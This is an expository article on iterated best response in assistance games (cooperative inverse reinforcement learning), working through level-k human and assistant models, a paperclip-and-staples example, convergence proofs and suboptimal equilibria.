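# Iterated best response in assistance games: how nested models of human and assistant approximate a joint solution

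## Assistance games, joint solutions and best responses

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI system working on the same task. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows which outcomes earn it, so the AI system has to infer her goal from what she does, and often has to act before it is certain. Researchers use the model to study value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their users want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model, calling it CIRL for short. Later papers prefer "assistance game" because, as *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* explains, "cooperative" already has another meaning in game theory. The older name is also a little narrower. In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell described CIRL as the simplest case of a wider class, which also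 includes games where the person is still finding out what she wants.

A policy is a rule that fixes what a player does in every situation the game can reach. Some pair of policies, one for the person and one for the AI assistant, earns the most reward on average, but it is hard to find, and iterated best response is a way to approximate it. The method starts with a simple model of the person, computes the assistant policy that serves such a person best, then computes how a person would best behave towards that assistant, and so on. *AssistanceZero* (2025) still described assistance games as solved only in toy problems, because an assistant that tracks its uncertainty about the reward faces a planning problem that is intractable in general, and because it needs an accurate model of how people respond to its actions. Iterated best response doesn't remove either difficulty, but it splits the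 planning into one-player problems and builds the more elaborate models of the person from a simple one.

### The game

The 2016 definition has these parts:

- S, the set of states the world can be in;
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the human (H) and to the assistant (R, for "robot");
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability that the next state is s′ after both have acted in state s;
- Θ, the set of possible goals, with θ for a single goal;
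- r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward, which both players receive and which depends on the goal;
- P₀(s₀, θ), a prior probability distribution over the first state and the goal;
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Play begins with a random draw of the first state and the goal from P₀. The human sees the goal and the assistant does not. Everything else is common to both: they know the prior, they see the state, and they see each other's actions. The assistant's policy can depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, so it cannot read the goal off the score. The goal stays the same throughout. A pair of policies (π_H, π_R) then has a single value,

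J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(s_t, a_H, a_R; θ) ],

which is the expected discounted sum of rewards, averaged over the goals the prior allows.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates these symbols with a kitchen task. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes), and by assumption she cannot say which. At every step, each player prepares one unit of an ingredient or nothing. The state is the food prepared so far, Θ contains the two recipes, and both players receive a reward of 1 if the meal she wanted is made and 0 otherwise.

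Papers differ on the order of moves. In the 2016 game, the players act simultaneously. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, let the human see the assistant's action before she commits to hers, reasoning that people can usually predict a robot's movement from its beginning. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, have the human move first so that the assistant can respond within the same step to what her action revealed.

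The assumption that the human knows her goal exactly and never changes it is strong. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that it can look "fishy", and that its plausibility depends on what θ stands for. It is wrong to treat θ as fixed if it stands for how she feels today. Something like her considered welfare may be fixed, but then the link from θ to her behaviour becomes very complicated.

### Reading an action

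The assistant's knowledge of the goal takes the form of a belief b, a probability distribution over Θ. It starts at the prior and changes by Bayes' rule whenever the human acts:

b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, b; θ) · b(θ).

In words, the new probability of a goal is proportional to its old probability times the probability that a human with that goal would have taken the action just seen. Dividing each of these products by their sum over all goals makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A goal that starts at probability zero stays there, so the prior has to give the true goal a probability above zero.

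*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives an example with two goals. A robot watches a person walk to a destination and has to infer whether walking on the grass is acceptable. It already knows that walking on the pavement always is. Suppose the robot initially assigns probability 1/2 to each possibility, and the person takes the pavement.

If grass is acceptable, a person who walks without trying to teach the robot finds the two routes equally good and takes each with probability 1/2. If it is not, she takes the pavement with probability 1. When the robot sees her take the pavement, Bayes' rule gives a weight of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 to "grass is fine" and 1 × 1/2 = 1/2 to "keep off", so the probability that grass is fine falls from 1/2 to 1/3. A person who knows that the robot is learning from her instead always crosses the grass when it is acceptable, in order to show this.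 She would never take the pavement if grass were fine, so if she does take it, the robot can conclude with certainty that it should keep off.

The robot saw the same walk in both cases. The cases differ in how the person would have walked if she had had the other goal, which the robot never observes. To update its beliefs about her goal, the robot therefore needs her whole policy, including how she would behave under goals she does not have. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify this as a distinctive feature of assistance games. In an ordinary planning problem with hidden information, the meaning of an observation is specified as part of the environment, like the error rate of a sensor, whereas in an assistance game it depends on the other player's policy.

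### Best response, equilibrium and joint optimum

A best response is a policy that earns the most expected reward J while the other player's policy stays fixed. The assistant's policy π_R is a best response to the human's policy π_H if J(π_H, π_R) ≥ J(π_H, π′) for every assistant policy π′. The human's best response is defined the same way, with the roles exchanged. An equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other. A joint optimum is a pair with the highest J of all pairs, and there may be more than one.

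A joint optimum is always an equilibrium. The players share the same reward, so if one of them deviates alone, the new pair of policies cannot score higher than the optimal pair, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue in one of their proofs. However, an equilibrium is not always a joint optimum, as a small signalling game shows.

Fisac and colleagues imagine a human who can press a blue or a red button, after which the robot picks up a blue or a red object. In the seemingly natural code, she presses the colour she wants and the robot picks up that colour. In the crossed code, she presses the other colour and the robot picks up the opposite of what she pressed. Both codes are equilibria. If she expects the robot to answer blue with red, she will press blue when she wants red, and given that she does so, the robot should keep answering blue with red. In their example, both codes work equally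 well. Suppose instead that the right object is worth 1, but pressing the colour she doesn't want lowers the payoff by 0.2 because it takes more time and concentration. Both players receive the same payoff, so each cell of the table holds one number.

| | Assistant fetches the colour pressed | Assistant fetches the other colour |
|---|---|---|
| **Human presses the colour she wants** | 1 | 0 |
| **Human presses the other colour** | −0.2 | 0.8 |

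The joint optimum is the top left cell, but the bottom right cell is also an equilibrium. If only the human switches, the pair drops from 0.8 to 0, and if only the assistant switches, it drops to −0.2. The players share every interest and each is playing a best response to the other, yet they get 0.2 less than they could and can improve only by switching together.

Computing the joint optimum would not settle how a real assistant should behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that finding the optimal pair of policies is not the same as "solving" the game, since that pair is what the two could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned her goal. An engineer can program the assistant but not the user. When Filan asked whether people should expect to reach an equilibrium, and how to use equilibrium analysis, Hadfield-Menell answered, "Carefully". He thinks the analysis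 is mainly useful for identifying limits, because if some part of the human's goal stays hidden even under the best pair of policies, no strategy by either player will reveal it in that game.

He worries about brittleness. Suppose a robot watches a person move through a maze to learn what she values. She could walk it as she would for her own benefit, or she could ignore the maze and use left and right as a binary code for her reward function. The code can carry far more information, but if her encoding and the robot's decoding do not match, the robot can perform arbitrarily badly. Under some codes, a small mismatch makes it pursue the opposite of what she wants. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), reports the same pattern for an assistant that helps a person choose repeatedly among options of unknown value. With purely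 communicative strategies, the assistant can learn optimally, but it does arbitrarily badly when it and the person use different codes.

### The circle, and a way to cut it

The human's best action depends on how the assistant will interpret it, and the correct interpretation depends on how she chooses her actions. In the grass example, taking the pavement when grass is acceptable is harmless if the robot assumes she is just walking, because it then draws only a weak conclusion, but it is a serious error if the robot assumes she is teaching. Whether the robot should assume that depends on whether she expects it to. Fisac and colleagues describe this as an infinite hierarchy of beliefs, in which the robot has a belief about the goal, the human needs a belief about the robot's belief, the robot needs a belief about hers, and so on.

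The circularity disappears if the human ignores the assistant. Malik and colleagues point out that if a cook picks ingredients based only on her recipe and what is already on the counter, the assistant can treat her as part of the environment and solve an ordinary one-player planning problem with a hidden state. Once she plans for what the assistant will come to believe, her choices depend on the assistant's plan, so the environment changes with it.

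People sometimes seem to plan this way. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that some users of recommender systems avoid clicking on things that interest them because they don't want to see more of the same, and that he gives robots better demonstrations because he knows which inference mistakes they tend to make. These are anecdotes, but they make it hard to defend a model in which the human never thinks about the assistant.

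One remedy is to plan for both players at once, as though a single coordinator wrote both policies. Iterated best response instead starts from a human policy that involves no assistant, then alternately computes each player's best response to the other.

The suggestion to use iterated best response first appears in a bracketed aside by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They prove that every CIRL game has an optimal pair of policies that depend only on the current state and the assistant's belief, so the rest of the history can be ignored. They add that this result can justify approximate methods that rely on the belief alone, and give iterated best response as an example. The result means that a search for good policies loses nothing by considering only those that use state and belief, which makes each best response easier to compute. But it doesn't show that a sequence of best responses ends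 at the optimal pair, and the button game already gives reason to doubt that it does.

The same paper does take the first steps of the sequence, in games where the human demonstrates a task and the robot later performs it alone. The starting policy is an expert demonstrator who maximises her immediate reward and ignores what the robot learns from her. The robot's best response is to infer her reward function from the demonstration, as in standard inverse reinforcement learning (inferring goals from observed behaviour), and then act on the average of its belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in some of these games the human's best response to that robot is to stop demonstrating as an expert would, giving up a little reward during the demonstration so that the robot understands her better. The robot's assumption that she demonstrates as an expert thus leads her to do otherwise,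 and a further round can compute the robot's best response to her new policy.

### Numbering the levels

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac number the policies in the order they are computed. H0 is a human who acts as if alone. R1 is an assistant that assumes she is H0, updates its belief on that basis and acts on the updated belief. H2 is a human who chooses each action by anticipating how R1 will interpret and respond to it. R3 is an assistant that interprets her actions as those of H2. The sequence can continue with H4 and R5.

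H0 and R1 carry the label "literal". H2 is "pedagogic", because she picks her actions partly for what they teach, and R3 is "pragmatic", a word Fisac and colleagues borrow from the study of language, where a pragmatic listener asks why a speaker chose these words over others. Milli and Dragan call R3 the pedagogic robot and count humans and robots separately, each from zero:

| Level | Responds to | Usual name | Label in Milli and Dragan |
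|---|---|---|---|
| H0 | nobody | literal human | H₀ |
| R1 | H0 | literal assistant | R₀ |
| H2 | R1 | pedagogic human | H₁ |
| R3 | H2 | pragmatic assistant | R₁ |

In general, their H_k is H(2k) here, and their R_k is R(2k+1). In particular, R₁ is the pragmatic assistant in their paper but the literal one here.

An n-th order human should be paired with an (n+1)-th order assistant, because that assistant is computed as a response to her. When H2 meets R3, the assistant has the right model of the human, but she chose her actions for R1 and may be mistaken about how R3 will interpret them. Both models are right only if H2 is already a best response to R3, in which case another round would change nothing and the pair is an equilibrium. Assistants at different levels, such as R1 and R3, can also hold different beliefs after the same history, because they attribute different policies to the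 human.

The labels specify who models whom but not how well each player responds, and the papers make different assumptions about that. Milli and Dragan have the assistant compute an exact best response, but they require only that the human's new policy do at least as well with the current assistant as her previous policy did. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac make H0, R1 and H2 Boltzmann-rational, so each chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(β × its value). A large β gives nearly perfect choices, and a β near zero gives nearly random ones. Only R3, the policy that runs on the actual robot, always picks the highest-value action.

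The idea of stopping the sequence after a few rounds comes from behavioural game theory, the study of how people actually play games, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge. In that field's level-k models, a level-0 player follows some simple rule, a level-1 player responds to level 0, and a level-2 player responds to level 1. Economists developed these models to describe people, whose strategic reasoning tends to be shallow. In an assistance game the cut-off also saves computation, and the two purposes can conflict. Milli and Dragan note that in theory both players always do better at a deeper level of the recursion, but the assistant gains only if the human reasons at the level it assumes, and whether she does is a question for experiments with people.

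## The levels of the recursion, worked through on one small game

A reader can compute all four levels by hand in a game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use as their main example. A human and an assistant make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, so p paperclips and q staples together are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. She knows θ. The assistant knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The human acts once, the assistant sees what she made and acts once, and the game ends. Their options, written as (paperclips, staples), are:

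| | Only paperclips | Some of each | Only staples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human** | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| **Assistant** | (90, 0) | (50, 50) | (0, 90) |

The human makes two items whatever she chooses. The assistant makes 90 items if it specialises and 100 if it doesn't, and this difference explains most of the results below.

Both players receive the value of everything made in the two rounds, with no discounting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a game with a learning phase, in which the human acts, and a deployment phase, in which the assistant acts, an apprenticeship game. Her two items add little to the total output, but they are the only evidence the assistant gets before it makes 90 or 100 more.

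### H0 and R1

H0 compares the immediate values of her options, which are 2θ for two paperclips, 1 for one of each, and 2(1 − θ) for two staples. She makes two paperclips if θ is above 1/2 and two staples if it is below. One of each is never strictly best, because its value is always the average of the other two. At θ = 1/2, all three options tie, and in the paper she makes one of each. Her output is worth 1.5 on average.

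R1 takes H0's rule and the prior as inputs. If it observes two paperclips, its posterior for θ is uniform between 1/2 and 1, with a mean of 3/4. At that mean, 90 paperclips are worth 67.5, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 staples are worth 22.5, so R1 makes 90 paperclips. By symmetry, it responds to two staples by making 90 staples.

The pair therefore produces 92 items of the kind she prefers, worth 92θ or 92(1 − θ), whichever is larger. The larger of θ and 1 − θ is spread evenly between 1/2 and 1 and averages 3/4, so H0 and R1 earn an average of 92 × 3/4 = 69. An assistant that ignored the demonstration would keep the prior mean of 1/2 and make 50 of each, and the pair would average 51.5. Learning from the demonstration adds 17.5 to the average, even though H0 isn't trying to teach.

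R1 is inverse reinforcement learning applied to this game, and H0 is the expert demonstrator that the method assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that many algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning amount to the inference step of a best response to some fixed model of the human.

Ramachandran and Amir make the model explicit in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the expert tries to maximise her total reward and that her policy does not change with what has happened so far. Their expert is Boltzmann-rational, with a parameter α in place of β that represents how much the learner trusts her to choose well. They infer a distribution over reward functions because behaviour rarely singles out one. In the supplies game, for example, two paperclips leave half of all values of θ possible. As α grows without bound, their expert approaches H0. The expert in their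 model never takes the learner into account.

### Why the mean is enough

R1 holds a whole distribution over θ but uses only its mean. In this game the reason is one line of algebra. If the assistant makes p paperclips and q staples, the expected value of its output is

E[θp + (1 − θ)q] = E[θ]·p + (1 − E[θ])·q.

Two beliefs with the same mean give every option the same expected value, however widely they spread around it.

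Ramachandran and Amir prove the general version, for tasks with many steps. For a fixed policy and starting state, the policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards in all the states, where each state's weight is the expected discounted number of visits to it. These weights depend on the policy and on how the world works, but not on the rewards. A policy's average value over uncertain rewards therefore equals its value under the average rewards, so the policy that is optimal for the average rewards has the highest expected value. An assistant that has finished learning can solve one ordinary planning problem instead of one for every reward function it considers possible.

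This shortcut has two conditions. The first is that the reward is linear in θ, as it is here. The theorem is about the mean reward function, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state it for the mean θ, which is equivalent only when the reward is linear. If a paperclip were worth θ² instead, the assistant would need the mean of θ². The second condition is that the assistant will get no more evidence. If it could still ask a question, it would have to consider the spread of its belief, since an answer is worth more when the assistant is less sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore claim the result only for the deployment phase.

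### An action H0 almost never takes

R1 also needs an answer to (1, 1), but Bayes' rule doesn't define a belief in that case. H0 makes one of each only when θ is exactly 1/2, which has probability zero under a uniform prior, so the formula for the new belief divides zero by zero. In his dissertation's calculation, Hadfield-Menell has R1 answer with 50 of each. That is the right answer if R1 takes H0's rule literally and concludes that θ = 1/2, since 50 of each are then worth 50, while 90 of either kind are worth only 45.

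Other ways of filling the gap give the same answer. If R1 treats the action as uninformative, it keeps the prior, whose mean is 1/2. If H0 is Boltzmann-rational with a finite β, she makes one of each with a probability that is positive at every θ and symmetric about θ = 1/2, so the mean is again 1/2.

The definition of a best response doesn't force this choice. H0 plays (1, 1) with probability zero, so an assistant that answered it with 90 paperclips would also average 69 with H0 and also be a best response to her. But (1, 1) would then lead to a total of 1 + 90θ, which never exceeds the larger of 92θ and 92(1 − θ). The human would have no reason to change her behaviour, and the recursion would stop at 69. Further progress therefore depends on R1 giving a sensible answer to an action that H0 never takes.

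### H2

H2 takes R1's three answers as given and adds up both rounds. Two paperclips lead to 92 paperclips in total, one of each leads to 51 of each, and two staples lead to 92 staples. She therefore compares

92θ, 51 and 92(1 − θ).

The middle option is her best choice when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.446 to 0.554). Outside that range she does what H0 does.

When θ = 0.49, the case that Hadfield-Menell uses, H0 would make two staples, worth 1.02, and R1 would follow with 90 staples, worth 45.9. H2 makes one paperclip and one staple, worth 1, and R1 follows with 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 in her own round and gains 4.1 in the assistant's. She teaches the assistant because her reward counts its output the same as her own, even though nobody has told her to teach and the reward contains no term for what the assistant learns.

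At each θ in the range, the gain is 51 minus what H0 and R1 would have earned. It is 5 at θ = 1/2 and falls in a straight line to zero at either end. Plotted against θ, the gain forms a triangle with height 5 and base 10/92, so the average gain is the triangle's area, 25/92, or about 0.27. H2 and R1 therefore earn about 69.27 on average.

That improvement is small compared with the 17.5 that R1 gained by learning from H0 at all. H2 behaves differently from H0 in only about 11% of cases, and the gain in those cases averages 2.5. The example proves that teaching can help, but its numbers don't show how much it helps in other games.

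A human can also use the middle signal too often. To illustrate the use of the mean, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a human who makes one of each whenever θ is between 1/3 and 2/3. The assistant's best responses to her are the same as R1's. But at θ = 0.6 she gets 51, when making two paperclips would have earned her 55.2. Averaged over all θ, this pair earns about 68.1, which is less than H0 and R1 earn with no teaching. The benefit of the middle signal depends on her reserving it for cases where 50 of each is close to what she wants.

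### R3, and the end of the recursion

R3 repeats R1's calculation with H2's rule in place of H0's. When it sees two paperclips, it concludes that θ is above 51/92, with a mean of about 0.777. When it sees one of each, it spreads its belief evenly from 41/92 to 51/92, with a mean of 1/2.

| Human makes | Mean θ for R1 | Mean θ for R3 | Both assistants make |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.750 | 0.777 | (90, 0) |
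| (1, 1) | 0.500 | 0.500 | (50, 50) |
| (0, 2) | 0.250 | 0.223 | (0, 90) |

R1 and R3 have different beliefs but take the same actions. The assistant has only three options, and it switches between them only when the mean crosses 4/9 or 5/9. Moving from 0.750 to 0.777 crosses neither. R3 is therefore the same policy as R1, so a human who responds to R3 faces the same comparison as H2 and makes the same choices. H2 and R3 are best responses to each other, so further rounds would change nothing.

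Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify this pair as the optimal equilibrium of the game. In a worse equilibrium, the two extreme signals have swapped meanings, but the sequence that begins with H0 instead reaches the joint optimum after one change to the human's policy. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac later identified a class of assistance games in which a single round of this kind solves the game exactly.

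The joint optimum still falls slightly short of the oracle value of about 69.28, the average reward the pair would earn if the assistant also knew θ. The human would then have nothing to communicate, so she would make what she likes best, adding 1.5 on average. The assistant would make 50 of each item when θ lies between 4/9 and 5/9 and 90 of the preferred item otherwise, adding about 67.78 on average.

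| Pair | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| H0 with an assistant that ignores her | 51.5 |
| H0 with R1 | 69 |
| H2 with R1, or H2 with R3 | about 69.27 |
| Oracle value | about 69.28 |

Before rounding, the shortfall is about 0.006, and nearly all of it is the reward that H2 gives up in her own round to send the middle signal. The rest comes from two narrow ranges of θ, one between 51/92 and 5/9 and the other its mirror image. In these ranges, an assistant that knew θ would make 50 of each, but the gain is smaller than the reward H2 would give up to send the signal. H2 closes about 98% of the gap that H0 and R1 left.

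### What the example proves about learning from demonstrations

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this game to prove their Theorem 3. Write π^E for the expert policy, which is H0, and br(π) for the best response to a policy π. The theorem states that there are apprenticeship games in which

br(br(π^E)) ≠ π^E.

The inner best response is R1 and the outer one is H2. In such games, a system built to learn from experts is an exact best response to the expert, but the two are not in equilibrium.

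The theorem is an existence claim, and in some games the expert demonstration remains the best one. For example, if the assistant in the supplies game could not make 50 of each, the human would gain nothing from a middle signal, and H2 would behave exactly like H0.

A conference reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues objected that the original proof was not mathematically sound, but did not say where it failed. The version in the dissertation is a few lines long and its arithmetic is correct. Its one weak point is the assistant's response to (1, 1). H0 never chooses that action, so the assistant has more than one best response to H0, and a different one would have left the human's policy unchanged. Assuming that H0 occasionally makes mistakes removes this problem, because (1, 1) then has a positive probability and making 50 of each becomes the only best response to it.

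Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude from the theorem that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the system learn quickly, even if these earn less immediate reward, and should not assume that demonstrations are expert. The researchers point out that wrong assumptions about users are a notorious source of software bugs.

In the supplies game, this particular wrong assumption does no harm, because R1 still makes the right choices for H2. But R1's beliefs about θ are wrong, and they could do harm if the assistant used them again. Suppose that after the human makes two paperclips, an unforeseen second job lets the assistant make either 30 paperclips or 100 staples. Paperclips are the better choice if the mean of θ is above about 0.769. R1 puts the mean at 0.750 and makes staples, while R3 puts it at 0.777 and makes paperclips, which is the right choice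 if the human is H2. A different problem arises if the human makes one of each. R1 then concludes that θ is exactly 1/2 and can't revise that belief by Bayes' rule, whatever it sees afterwards, although H2's θ could be anywhere between 0.446 and 0.554.

The prediction about experienced users goes beyond what the theorem establishes. A second reviewer fairly remarked that the prediction did not seem closely related to the text before it. H2 is what a person would do if she knew the assistant's policy, including how it responds when she makes one of each, and worked out the totals. She couldn't learn that response by watching the assistant serve people like H0, who never make one of each, so she would have to try it or be told. In the 2016 paper's experiment, a navigating robot estimated the reward better from demonstrations computed to teach it than from expert ones, but the human was simulated,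 so the experiment doesn't show whether real people would learn the response. A third reviewer asked for results from real settings for this reason.

### Does the result depend on the players having different options?

The same reviewer asked whether the human departs from expert behaviour only because she and the assistant have different actions, and what would happen if they had the same ones.

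The effect disappears if both players can make the same products. Suppose the assistant can also make only (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2). It copies whatever H0 makes. The human compares 4θ, 2 and 4(1 − θ), which are twice the values that H0 compares, so she chooses as H0 does. If both have the assistant's larger machine instead, H0 already makes 50 of each whenever θ is between 4/9 and 5/9. The assistant again copies her, and she has no reason to change.

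This holds for any list of products in a game of one demonstration and one response, as long as the reward is linear in θ. Each product that H0 makes is the best over some interval of θ. When she makes it, the assistant's belief and the mean of that belief both lie within that interval. The product that is best for her θ is therefore also best for the mean, and the assistant can do no better than copy it. A human who expects to be copied earns double the value of whatever she makes, so she makes what is best for her θ. Expert demonstration and imitation are then best responses to each other, and together they reach the oracle value.

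So the reviewer was right that the result in this example comes from the difference between the players' products. But formally identical action sets would not make expert demonstration optimal. Both players could have the same three buttons, marked "paperclips", "both" and "staples", with the number of items depending on the round. The definition of an assistance game allows this because the state of the original game already includes the round number. The action sets would then be the same, the payoffs would not change, and H2 would still press "both" between 41/92 and 51/92.

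The outcome depends on whether the human's best action on her own separates the values of θ that the assistant needs to distinguish. These are values below 4/9, between 4/9 and 5/9, and above 5/9, because the assistant's bonus for mixing makes 50 of each the best choice in the middle range. H0's behaviour reveals only which side of 1/2 θ is on. H2 shifts her boundaries towards 4/9 and 5/9, by an amount that depends on the stakes. If the assistant's output were a fiftieth as large (1.8 items of one kind or 1 of each), she would make one of each only when θ is between 9/19 and 10/19, or roughly 0.474 and 0.526. As its output grows, her boundaries approach 4/9 and 5/9.

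The mismatch can also run the other way. Suppose the human can make 1.2 of each, while the assistant can make 90 of one kind or 45 of each. On her own, she would mix whenever θ is between 0.4 and 0.6. If the assistant answers a mixture with a mixture, she does better to mix only when θ is within about 0.002 of 1/2. Outside that range, the pair loses more from a mixed signal in the assistant's round than it gains in hers.

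In longer tasks, a difference in starting position can be enough to make an expert's demonstration less useful to the robot. In the navigation experiment, the demonstrator and the robot can make the same moves on the same map, but Hadfield-Menell explains that the robot begins its own run from a random place. An expert who heads straight for the highest reward and stays there shows little about the rest of the map, where the robot may have to start.

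## What alternating exact best responses guarantees and where it gets stuck

The recursion reached the joint optimum of the supplies game after a single change to the human's policy. In every assistance game, alternating exact best responses never lowers the expected reward, and in a finite game it ends at an equilibrium. But reaching the joint optimum depended on where the recursion began. From other starting policies, the same procedure can stop at a pair of policies whose expected reward is a small fraction of the joint optimum's.

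### Why the reward never falls

Suppose each policy in the sequence is an exact best response to the one before it. Then

J(H0, R1) ≤ J(H2, R1) ≤ J(H2, R3) ≤ J(H4, R3) ≤ …

The first inequality holds because H2 is the best human policy against R1, so it does at least as well against R1 as H0 does. The second holds because R3 is the best assistant policy against H2, so it does at least as well against H2 as R1 does. Every later inequality follows from one of these two arguments. In the supplies game, the first three terms are 69, 69.27 and 69.27.

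Milli and Dragan use the same chain in their proof, which covers any game with a common payoff. Without a common payoff, alternating best responses may never end. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ, so whoever moves next always switches. In an assistance game, a step that helps one player helps the other by the same amount, so the other player has no reason to undo it.

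The chain compares each pair only with the pair before it, so it doesn't show that R3 would do better than R1 for a person who keeps behaving as H0.

The process must stop if the game has finitely many goals, actions and steps, and each player keeps the current policy unless another earns strictly more. Each player then has finitely many deterministic policies, at least one of which is always a best response. Every switch raises J, so no pair of policies can recur and the switching has to end. The final pair is an equilibrium because neither player can earn more by switching alone. If players could also switch when policies tie, a player could keep switching among equally good policies forever.

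The supplies game isn't finite, because θ can take any value between 0 and 1, but the argument still works. The assistant has three possible answers to each of three demonstrations, which makes 3³ = 27 policies. Each time it switches policies, it raises the reward the human can get with her next response, so it never returns to one it has left.

The number of policy pairs also limits how long the process can take, but this number is usually too large for the limit to be useful. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) counts the pairs in a game where the human acts once and the assistant answers once. With N goals, M_H human actions and M_A assistant actions, there are M_H^N × M_A^(M_H) pairs, or 10²⁰ if there are ten of each.

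This proof belongs to the study of potential games, which Monderer and Shapley (1996) developed. A potential is a single function of all the players' strategies that rises whenever one player makes a change that benefits that player. In an assistance game, J is itself a potential. *Potential Games*, a set of lecture slides by Yildiz (2024), states that in any potential game, the potential rises along every sequence of one-player improvements. If the game is finite, such a sequence can't be longer than the number of strategy combinations, and a sequence that nobody can extend ends at an equilibrium.

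Players in a potential game can have different rewards, as in Yildiz's example of a market where rival firms choose how much to produce. An assistant and a human also play a potential game if the assistant maximises J and the human maximises J minus an effort cost that depends only on her policy. The potential is J minus that cost, so alternating best responses still stops. J itself may fall along the way, because she will sometimes give up shared reward to save effort.

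### A stable pair with an inverted code

Now start the supplies game from a different assistant. When the human makes two staples, this assistant makes 90 paperclips, and when she makes two paperclips, it makes 90 staples. It still answers one of each with 50 of each. The human's three options are then worth

- two staples: 2(1 − θ) + 90θ = 2 + 88θ;
- one of each: 1 + 50 = 51;
- two paperclips: 2θ + 90(1 − θ) = 90 − 88θ.

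Her best response is to make two staples when θ is above 49/88 (about 0.557), two paperclips when θ is below 39/88 (about 0.443), and one of each in between. In the first two cases, she makes the product she likes less because doing so gets her 90 of the one she likes more.

When the assistant sees two staples from this human, its belief about θ is uniform between 49/88 and 1, with a mean of about 0.778, so its best response is to make 90 paperclips. The two policies are in equilibrium, so the process stops at once.

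Without the middle option, the human would get the larger of 2 + 88θ and 90 − 88θ, which averages 2 + 88 × 3/4 = 68. The middle option raises this average by the area of a triangle with height 5 and base 10/88, which is 25/88, or about 0.28. The pair therefore earns about 68.28 on average, compared with about 69.27 at the joint optimum. Most of the 0.99 difference arises in the human's own round, where two items of the wrong kind are worth 0.5 on average and two of the right kind are worth 1.5.

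The two codes can also meet in mismatched pairs:

| | Assistant reads staples as "make staples" | Assistant reads staples as "make paperclips" |
|---|---|---|
| **Human shows what she wants (H2)** | 69.27 | 24.80 |
| **Human shows the opposite** | 23.87 | 68.28 |

If one player abandons the inverted code while the other keeps it, the pair's score falls by more than 40 points. No sequence of one-player improvements can therefore gain the last 0.99 points, because the first change would lower the score.

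The loss is small in this example only because the human makes so few items, two against the assistant's 90. Suppose she could make 80 items and the assistant 90, each all of one kind. The natural code would earn 170 × 3/4 = 127.5. The inverted code would earn 80 × 1/4 + 90 × 3/4 = 87.5, nearly a third less, and it would still be an equilibrium. If her output exceeded 90, she would lose more by making the wrong product than she gained from the assistant's response, so she would break the code and the bad equilibrium would disappear.

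### When an equilibrium has to be optimal

Economists encountered the gap between equilibrium and optimum in the theory of teams, which studies groups whose members share a payoff but have different information. *Team Decision Problems* (Radner and Marschak, 1955) is an early paper in that field. Team theorists call a set of policies person-by-person optimal if no member can improve the team's result by changing only their own policy. For two players, such a set of policies is an equilibrium.

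*Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) credits Radner with the first theorem linking this kind of one-member test to the optimum for the whole team. Roughly, if the team's cost is convex and differentiable in all the members' decisions jointly, and no member's decision changes what another observes, then any policies that pass the test for small changes are optimal. Krainak and colleagues later relaxed Radner's technical conditions, and *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) generalises both results. More simply, if only one policy combination is person-by-person optimal, it must be the team optimum. *Optimal Policies for Convex Symmetric Stochastic Dynamic Teams and their Mean-field Limit* (2019) uses this argument in a proof. The argument holds in an assistance game because a joint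 optimum is always an equilibrium.

Assistance games usually fail these conditions. The assistant learns about the goal by watching the human, so her decisions change what it observes. The payoff is also not concave (the mirror image of a convex cost), as the button game shows. Its two equilibria earn 1 and 0.8, and its two mismatched pairs earn 0 and −0.2. If each player tosses a coin to choose a code, all four pairs are equally likely and the average payoff is 0.4. A concave payoff would be at least 0.9 at this midpoint between the equilibria. A player who switches from one good code to the other alone lowers the payoff.

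Concavity alone doesn't guarantee a joint optimum either. Suppose the human picks a number x between 0 and 1, the assistant picks y from the same range, and both receive x + y − 3|x − y|. This payoff is concave and reaches its maximum of 2 at x = y = 1. If both players are at 0.2, they receive 0.4. Raising x alone to 0.3 reduces the payoff to 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the human stays at 0.2, and by symmetry so does the assistant. Every pair of equal numbers is an equilibrium, because the payoff has a sharp ridge along x = y and neither player can move along it alone. Radner's requirement that the cost be differentiable excludes such ridges.

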